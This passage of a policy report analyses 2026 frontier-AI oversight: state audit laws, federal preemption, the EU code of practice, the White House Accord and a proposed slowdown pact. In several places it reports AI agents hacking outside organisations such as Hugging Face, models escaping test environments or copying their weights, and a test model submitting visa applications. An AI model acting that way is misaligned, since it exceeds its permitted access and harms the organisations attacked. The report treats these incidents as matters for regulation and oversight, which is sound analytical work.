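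Whether the auditor checks the tests or only the paperwork depends largely on what the framework promises. The law doesn't require the auditor to repeat any test or to judge whether a danger threshold makes sense. If the framework promises particular tests, an auditor who takes the job seriously will want to see the transcripts and scores, and has a right to them. If it promises only "appropriate evaluations", the auditor can check little more than whether some evaluation took place.

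New York's law could make the Illinois audits stronger. Illinois asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's office can also write rules to implement the law. A company will probably publish one framework for the whole country, so if New York insists on specific promises, the auditor in Illinois will be able to check them.

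The fines alone will not deter much, since even $3 million is about half an hour's revenue for OpenAI. Compulsory audits raise the chance that a company is caught breaking its promises, but most of the deterrence would have to come from publication, so it matters how much a company can redact.

### How the companies acted

OpenAI's position had changed considerably since SB 1047. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three states' nearly identical laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". The endorsement came before Pritzker signed SB 315, and therefore before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so public embarrassment over the attack cannot explain it.

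The companies' support for the three laws is evidence against the broadest form of Wiener's suspicion, that they want no regulation at all. A company planning to skip its tests would have had good reason to fight a yearly audit, and SB 315 passed the House with no votes against it. But a company might support the laws because they are easy to obey, or because it hopes that Congress will copy them and stop other states from passing stricter ones. Support for a law with a $1 million fine is weaker evidence of a company's intentions than support for SB 1047 would have been.

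In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political committee whose funders included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against Alex Bores. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, so the campaign was not OpenAI's. Still, a legislator considering a similar bill would notice that the president of a company that later praised the law had helped pay for attacks on its sponsor. That gives stronger grounds for Wiener's distrust than anything OpenAI wrote about these bills.

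### The argument for one federal rule

Developers sell the same models in every state, so rules that differ between states could make them do the same work several times. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, called for "one federal rulebook for AI" for this reason. There is also a democratic argument for federal rules, because an audit that Illinois requires of a California company affects people across the country who had no vote on it.

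The laws in California, New York and Illinois are a weak example of a harmful patchwork because they share most of their definitions and duties. A company that can report incidents within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, can also meet California's 15-day deadline. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal law if the state finds that law at least as strict on incident reports and audits, so developers wouldn't have to comply with both separately. The complaint about a patchwork would be stronger if ten states each required their own audit, since Illinois has no similar arrangement for accepting another state's audit.

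Many state officials want a federal law too. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). The main dispute is over *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress could set a *floor*, which lets states add stricter rules, or a *ceiling*, which doesn't. If Congress required safety frameworks but no audits, a floor would leave the Illinois audit requirement in place and a ceiling would override it.

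### Attempts to block state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into its budget bill. The ban would have removed the state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to take it out. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were looking for another way to pass similar language.

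President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with AI laws that the administration considers "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued in response that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order cannot repeal them, but the threat of lawsuits and lost money may discourage states from passing more. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

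In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement arguing that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. That act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems, and Colorado had replaced it in May, before any court ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither case would settle whether a state can require safety tests and audits. The commission's argument looks weaker for such requirements, because Congress has passed no testing law for them to conflict with.

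Congress can override state laws but has not agreed on how. A bipartisan draft in June would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On November 19 one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, instead proposed a federal minimum that states could exceed. That would require deciding which state laws are stricter than the federal one, which may be hard if, for example, a state requires faster reports about fewer kinds of incident.

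As of December 2026, no federal statute blocks the three states' laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but sees a chance of a federal standard. Trump could still veto such a standard, so New York and Illinois will probably start enforcing their laws before Congress settles the question.

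## The European Union's code of practice

Companies that offer their most powerful models in Europe already have a legal duty to test them. The EU's AI Act states this duty in a few broad sentences, and a code of practice published on July 10, 2025, fills in the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and persuade the regulator that its own methods are good enough.

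### What the law requires

The strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which means roughly that they are among the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives developers of these models four duties:

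1. evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing
2. assess and reduce the systemic risks of developing, releasing or using it
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

Developers must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing such a model.

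A developer can rely on the code to show that it meets the four duties until a European technical standard replaces it. A developer that follows neither the code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether those means are adequate. Under the code's terms, signing and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### What a signatory adds

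The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with dangerous models. It turns the Act's general duties into specific ones (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

| Subject | Article 55 | The code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Not mentioned | Measurable risk levels with a safety margin; an unredacted copy for the regulator |
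| Going ahead with a model | Reduce systemic risks | No development, release or use unless the developer judges the risks acceptable |
| Report on each model | Document adversarial testing | A full report to the regulator, normally by the day of release |
| Outside evaluation | Not mentioned | Required, with two exceptions |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

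The framework must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, the developer defines levels of danger, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimates when a future model will reach it. The safety margin must allow for tests that failed to reveal a model's full ability and for safeguards that people may bypass.

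Anthropic has signed the code, whose rule on when developers may go ahead resembles the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. The rule makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. But each developer writes its own definition of acceptable risk, so Anthropic could try to include its argument about competitors in its definition. The regulator would then have to decide whether that definition satisfied the Act.

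Developers send the model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The report contains much that a system card does not show. The developer must supply all the relevant test results, explain how hard its testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. A developer whose testers made little effort would find it hard to hide this without lying to the regulator.

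The developer must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them. It can redact the report only where national security law requires redaction. An export order like the one against Fable 5 might qualify, but an informal White House request, like the one that kept new models from British testers in September 2026, would not seem to.

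A developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it promptly sends a shorter one explaining why it is releasing the model. The AI Office might therefore not see the test results until three weeks after customers get the model.

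The public sees even less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks. California's SB 53 provides more information to the public than the code does, but less to the regulator.

### Outside evaluators

A developer that signs the code must have both its own staff and independent evaluators test a model. The independent evaluators cannot depend on the developer financially or take its instructions about their conclusions. They get the same kind of access as the internal team, including, where appropriate, to a version of the model without safeguards. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

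A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least about as safe as an earlier model that already counts as safe. The developer has to show that it expects no materially different kind of danger and that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. This exception makes sense for a small, cheap version of an existing model, but it should rarely cover a new frontier model, whose main attraction is that it can do more.

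The other exception is easier to abuse. It applies when a developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Few people have the necessary skills, so this could happen to an honest company as well as to one that offers poor terms. The developer must explain the failure to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but it can still release the model.

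After release, signatories must give some independent researchers free access to their most capable models and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Models no more dangerous than a safe predecessor are again exempt. Signatories cannot retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and can normally delay the researchers' publications by no more than 30 business days. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed METR's review of its August 2026 Risk Report.

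### Incident deadlines

The deadlines run from the moment a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

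A developer must also report harm that it reasonably suspects its model caused. It must send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The five-day rule fits the attack on Hugging Face far better than SB 53 does, because it applies even when nobody is hurt. OpenAI found evidence against its agents on July 20, 2026, so a report would have been due by July 25. The code also requires developers to look for incidents, such as by checking police reports, the press and social media, so they have less of an excuse for not knowing about one than they do in California.

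### Who signed and who refused

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that probably have no model dangerous enough for the safety chapter to matter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

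Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said it created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back frontier AI in Europe. He had a point that the code goes beyond the Act, since Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators or set incident deadlines in days. But someone has to decide what "adversarial testing" and "undue delay" mean in practice, and a company that rejects the code's interpretations faces more legal uncertainty, at least until the Commission accepts the company's own.

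xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright rules overreached. It now has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency. Since xAI accepted the part about testing, its partial refusal gives no support to Wiener's suspicion. Meta's refusal gives a little, although Meta rejected the copyright chapter at the same time and its stated reasons do not separate the two.

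### Timetable and fines

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models released before the duties took effect have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The EU has since delayed other parts of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

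The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. If releasing a model early raised this company's revenue by 1%, a month's head start would be worth about $42 million, and a 3% chance of the maximum fine would cancel the gain. Actual fines would probably be lower, because they must be proportionate and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce them.

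The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. When it sets a fine, it must take into account promises made in the code, which may give companies another reason to sign. It can restrict a model's sale, or require the developer to withdraw or recall it.

### The first months of enforcement

In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions do not suffice.

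The AI Office used one of those powers within weeks. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to August 24, 2026, and reports that developers of the most advanced models got extra questions about Article 55. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests and describes them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

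By July 31, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' attacks on other organisations, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The AI Office's power to demand more than the companies chose to give it is the clearest difference so far between the European system and a purely voluntary one. METR and Redwood had to accept OpenAI's limits on their investigation.

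On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far, though, the AI Office is publicly known to have issued only questions and warnings. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in these first months will help determine whether developers treat the code as a serious framework or a "voluntary gesture".

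The office may not have enough people to check what it receives. In spring 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people working on safety. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people, which would leave it with fewer than 100 even if all of them worked on safety.

### Models that escape during testing

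The Act may not cover the incidents that prompted these requests, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from a laboratory.

Some lawyers think the exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Uuk has the better argument about what the law should do, because a company suffers the same damage when an agent breaks into its systems whether or not customers can buy the model. The wording supports him less, because the exemption depends on whether the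 model was on the market. A developer could therefore be liable for an attack by an agent built on a released model but not for the same attack by an agent built on an unreleased one.

The code covers the whole life of a model, including development before release. However, the Act's definitions override the code's wherever they conflict, so the code may not solve the problem for signatories. A court may have to settle the question unless the EU amends the definition.

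### Whether the legal backstop works

The law seems to have helped the Commission get signatures. Mistral had published no safety framework by the end of 2025, despite its promise in Seoul, yet it signed a code that requires one for its most advanced models. Signing was probably the easiest way for Mistral to meet legal duties it could not avoid.

It is less clear that signing changed what companies did. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* still gave Mistral an F and xAI a D for their frameworks. The graders may have missed a framework that only the AI Office had seen, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. If the two companies still get grades this low in 2027, signing will look much less valuable.

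In May 2026, 30 members of the European Parliament demanded that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access to new AI hacking tools. The Commission warned that it would use its August powers to obtain Anthropic's Mythos model if necessary, IAPP reported. ENISA is now testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under a voluntary arrangement that took five months to reach, a long wait for access to a model that people are already using. The timing suggests that the pressure helped, though The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether it led to the agreement.

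#### Industry's part in the drafting

The lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory complained in 2025 that developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while civil-society groups had much less access. The exceptions to outside evaluation and the narrow duty to publish are the kinds of provision companies would have wanted, though better access does not prove that they weakened the text. The drafters admitted to "difficult trade-offs" in a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but called the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

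Companies also pushed for stricter rules when it suited them. HackerOne, a security firm that runs bug bounty programmes, recommended that the code include such programmes and red-teaming. HackerOne reports in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that the final text reflects many of its suggestions. The code would probably not require outsiders to test models without their safeguards if developers had controlled the drafting.

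#### The burden on European companies

In July 2025 the heads of several dozen European companies, including Mistral's, asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years. They had some reason to worry about the cost, since a large American company can pay for four weeks of evaluation more easily than a European startup can.

For now, however, the safety chapter probably affects very few European companies. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 developers worldwide would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, and small companies can file less detailed reports. The drafters also warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. The Commission can raise the threshold, and should do so if it starts to cover models well behind the frontier. Otherwise the complaint about the burden will become more convincing, and the AI Office will have to spend its limited time on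 models that pose little danger.

#### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI tried to use the European code to reduce its duties in California. In its August 2025 letter to Newsom, it asked the state to treat developers as compliant with state law if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It is reasonable not to want to write the same report twice, and the code is stricter than SB 53 about outside evaluation.

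But OpenAI wanted a signature on the code to count as compliance, which even the EU does not accept. California would have had to trust a regulator in Brussels to notice violations from reports that Californians could not read. SB 53 became law without this provision. A better version would let a company send California the same unredacted report that it sends the AI Office, and leave the state free to act on it.

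## The 2026 White House Accord

The Trump administration responded to the summer's incidents with a new set of voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and OpenAI president Greg Brockman also signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments in 2023, did not sign the accord.

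"Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but the administration uses the term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). An executive order signed the same day as the accord directed federal agencies to use it the same way. The accord therefore covers the frontier models that companies already train and sell.

### The four layers

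The document has one page of text and one of signatures. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of the text, each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
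2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards.

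If a model in training tries to leave its test environment, the controls should stop it and alert the staff. The internal team should find out whether the alert arrived in time, and the auditor should check the team's account. The committee should hear from the internal team, the auditor and the people who run the controls.

That direct route to the board may be the most useful part of the accord. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears only from executives might never learn of such warnings. Under the accord, it should hear from the teams themselves, although the text doesn't protect employees who tell the directors something the chief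 executive would rather keep quiet.

A board committee also has limits. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who obstruct him. Directors of any company answer to its shareholders, who may lose money from a delay that benefits the public. Still, shareholders can sometimes sue directors who fail to act on clear warnings, so a written report to the board is harder to ignore than a complaint to a manager.

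The accord sets no penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. On future legislation, the text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The companies say they are committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them.

### Compared with the 2023 commitments

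| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming of major new models | Monitoring of models during training and deployment | Covers more of a model's life, but names no method |
| Outside checks | Experts help to find flaws in models | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | Firmer |
| Responsibility inside the company | Not covered | An internal team and a board committee | New |
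| Models that break into other systems | Testers pay attention to models that use tools or copy themselves | Controls must stop unintended hacking and access | Firmer |
| Public reports | A report on each major new model, including its safety tests | Not covered | Missing |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings to set standards | Weaker |
| Theft of model weights | Security for unreleased weights | Not covered | Missing |
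| Flaw reports, watermarks, research on bias and privacy | A commitment on each | Not covered | Missing |
| Models covered | Those more powerful than the existing frontier, or than the company's own best | "Frontier models", with no definition | Broader but vaguer |
| How long it lasts | Until regulations cover much the same issues | No end date | Firmer |
| Penalties | None | None | No change |

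The accord divides responsibility within a company better than the 2023 text did. In 2023, a company could have kept its red-teaming promise by commissioning a test and filing the results. Now it has promised to have someone check whether the safeguards work and to report the findings to its directors. The accord also avoids the risk, present in the 2023 text, that a weak testing law would release companies from a stronger promise.

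The loss of public reporting is serious because Wang and colleagues could score companies on the 2023 commitments only by using documents the companies had published about what they did. A company can keep every promise in the accord and publish nothing about its tests. The earlier reporting promise hasn't lapsed, but the current White House is unlikely to remind companies of it.

The accord also lets each company decide what its controls should achieve. The auditor assesses whether those controls are "operating as intended", a phrase that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes from the text. If a company intends its monitoring to catch half of all escape attempts and it catches half, the controls are operating as intended. An audit under the Illinois law has a similar weakness, but the company has at least published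 the framework that the auditor uses.

### The deadlines announced in December

The accord gave no dates. On December 3, after a meeting with the six signatories, the White House announced five commitments with deadlines. (Its statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI; Musk heads both.) The deadlines in the table come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The last two columns assume that companies publish no more than the commitments require.

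| Deadline | Commitment | What the public can check | Who can check the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Nothing, unless the company announces the team | The company's staff and board |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Nothing, unless the company or the auditor announces the contract | The company and the auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap appears and how specific it is | The auditor, on whether it is realistic |
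| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards | The company's staff, board and auditor |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Nothing, unless the company reports the meeting | The directors |

Government officials could ask about any of these commitments, but the accord gives them no power to demand an answer. Only the roadmap has to be public. On January 1, readers will be able to see which companies have announced one and whether it sets specific deadlines. Outsiders will be able to check the other commitments only if companies volunteer evidence, such as the auditor's name and the terms of its access.

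Some of the commitments require little. Several of the companies already have teams that monitor safety, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with outside evaluators for years. A company might therefore meet two of the December deadlines by giving an existing team and an existing evaluator new titles. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting by January 31, so a company that tried and failed to find a date would still have met the commitment.

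Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor hired on December 31 could deliver its first report the following March or in 2029, and the public might not see it either way.

### Who might enforce it

The accord has an official overseer of sorts. On October 4, Trump announced that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, and its officials negotiated the December deadlines.

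The task force has also gone beyond the text of the accord, which doesn't mention incident reports. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, which prompted the task force's first "action" (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By October 16 the task force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

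The government's recall of Fable 5 in June gave companies reason to take such warnings seriously. But a threat of unspecified action is a poor substitute for a rule, because companies cannot tell which incidents they must report, and the administration can apply the threat more harshly to companies it dislikes than to those it favours.

Other laws could enforce parts of the accord indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a company that falsely advertised an independent audit. If a company writes the accord's four layers into its published safety framework, California can fine it for ignoring them, and New York and Illinois will be able to do the same from January 1, 2027. A company can avoid the risk of these fines by leaving the accord out of its framework, so whether the six signatories include it will be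 a good test of how firmly they mean to be bound.

### The case for the accord

The accord's main advantage is speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028. A voluntary system is also easier to change. If auditors find in 2027 that they are checking the wrong controls, the companies can rewrite the standards at their next meeting without waiting for a legislature.

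Supporters also think the companies themselves should be responsible for AI safety. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for it. Zuckerberg stressed that several layers of auditing and control would help the public trust the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

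Another argument is that Congress wasn't going to act soon. Two weeks before the signing, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers were far from a consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared beside Trump and the executives on September 29 but promised only "steady hands", not legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). If a strong law would never pass, even a weak promise in 2026 may well be better than waiting for one. However, the president's opposition was one reason a law was unlikely, so his administration can't use the delay as an independent argument for doing without one.

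Competition with China gives supporters another reason to prefer promises. Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, Basu writes, and vowed that day not to "stifle" the technology. Supporters worry that American companies would lose time to rules that Chinese developers can ignore at home. This is a serious argument against making companies wait months for permission to release a model. It is much weaker against a legal duty to be audited, because an auditor can examine a company's controls while the company keeps releasing models, and the same audit takes no longer under a law than under an accord.

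### The case against it

The basic objection to the accord is that nobody can enforce it, which was also Wiener's objection to the companies' earlier promises. The accord did not change his mind, and he still wanted a law after his election to Congress in November.

Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Two months later he proposed a federal law requiring audits. He has an interest in rules that bind his competitors as well as Anthropic, but his reasoning is hard to fault. A company that pays for a demanding audit under the accord has no assurance that the other five will do the same.

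The companies also choose their own auditors. Illinois allows this too, but with rules on financial ties, access and publication that the accord lacks. The accord requires the auditor to be "independent" but does not define the term. A company could hire a firm that also sells it consulting services, withhold the most embarrassing records and leave the report unpublished without clearly breaking its promise.

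Meta's behaviour gives Wiener's suspicion some support. The company refused to sign the European code of practice, which requires outside evaluation and is backed by law, but then signed the American accord, which promises an outside audit without legal backing. Meta seems to object more to legal consequences than to outside scrutiny. It may expect to break its promises, or it may fear that a regulator will misread vague rules. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents and have supported compulsory audits, so the accord gives much less reason to suspect them of wanting to avoid checks.

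### The alternatives in Congress

Federal legislation moved slowly in the same months. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies when members of the Senate Commerce Committee held bipartisan talks in September.

A separate bill would have made safety reviews mandatory, but one senator's objection reportedly stopped it on the day of the signing. The Senate can pass a bill quickly, without a recorded vote, if nobody objects, but a single objection sends it back to the slow procedure. It was much easier that day to get six signatures on a promise than to get a law through the Senate, but the bill's failure doesn't show how most senators would have voted.

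The accord's importance could depend on the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would limit state laws on frontier AI. If Congress passed the bill with strong federal duties, the law would cover much of what the accord covers and make it enforceable. If the duties were weak, states could not fill the gap, and the public would have to rely on the accord for anything stricter. Lori Trahan's later proposal for a federal minimum avoids that danger.

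### The pact proposed by three state lawmakers

In September Wiener joined Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, in proposing a different kind of agreement. Developers would agree to pace frontier AI development, and independent outsiders would verify that they did. By contrast, signatories of the accord can train models as fast as they like, provided that their controls operate as intended.

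Wiener's proposed pact is a promise by companies, even though he has argued since 2024 that the public shouldn't depend on such promises. Verification deals with part of his complaint. If companies will find out when one of them breaks the pact, each is more willing to join and more likely to comply.

The invented payoffs used earlier for safety testing can show how much verification matters. Suppose that two developers each earn 6 points a round when both hold back. A developer that secretly races ahead earns 8, and once its rival notices, both race and earn 4 in every later round. Let *q* be the chance that verifiers catch a cheat in any one round, and let *d* be how much a developer values the next round compared with the present one. Holding back for ever is worth 6/(1 − *d*). If *V* is the value of cheating until caught, then

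*V* = 8 + *d*[*q* × 4/(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*V*].

Solving for *V* and comparing the two values shows that holding back is the better choice when *d* is at least 1/(1 + *q*). If verifiers always catch a cheat, this minimum is one half, as before. If they catch one in four, a developer needs to value the next round at least 80% as much as the present one. If they catch three in four, the minimum falls to about 57%. Good inspectors can therefore sustain a pact between companies that would be too impatient to keep it under poor inspection.

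The calculation leaves out a company that cheats because it thinks there will be no later rounds. If it expects its next model to give it a permanent lead, it has little reason to care what its rivals do afterwards. Verification would expose the cheating, perhaps in time for a government to step in, but the pact itself could not stop it. Wiener's demand for a law is strongest in this case.

His proposal fits his distrust of promises if the pact is a stopgap while legislatures work on binding rules, but is hard to reconcile with it if the pact replaces those rules. The Biden administration also meant its 2023 commitments to serve until regulation was in place, and more than three years later Congress has yet to pass that regulation.

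### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Any pact of this kind could be challenged as an illegal agreement among competitors. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to such an agreement, AP reported.

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to make less of a product is a classic example, because customers get less choice and may pay more. An agreement to delay better chatbots could look much the same to a subscriber.

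The suit looks weak if it rests only on the public statements. The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed with each other, and several executives saying publicly that AI should slow down is weak evidence that they did, since each may simply believe it. American law also generally protects competitors that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would limit competition.

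An actual pact would be much more exposed to antitrust liability, and good intentions might not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the court held that a defendant can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

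The accord carries less risk because each company promises to check its own controls, not to delay a product. The regular meetings on standards need more care. Competitors can usually agree on a safety standard, but a discussion of how to test a model could easily turn into one about when to release it.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. They may both be right, since a company can test its models and hire an auditor without asking its rivals, but a joint slowdown requires their agreement. The pauses of 2026 were lawful because each company acted alone, and they achieved little for the same reason.

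In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could abuse an exemption by using safety as an excuse to keep prices high or shut out a new competitor. Independent verification would help prevent that too, if the verifiers also checked that companies discussed only safety.

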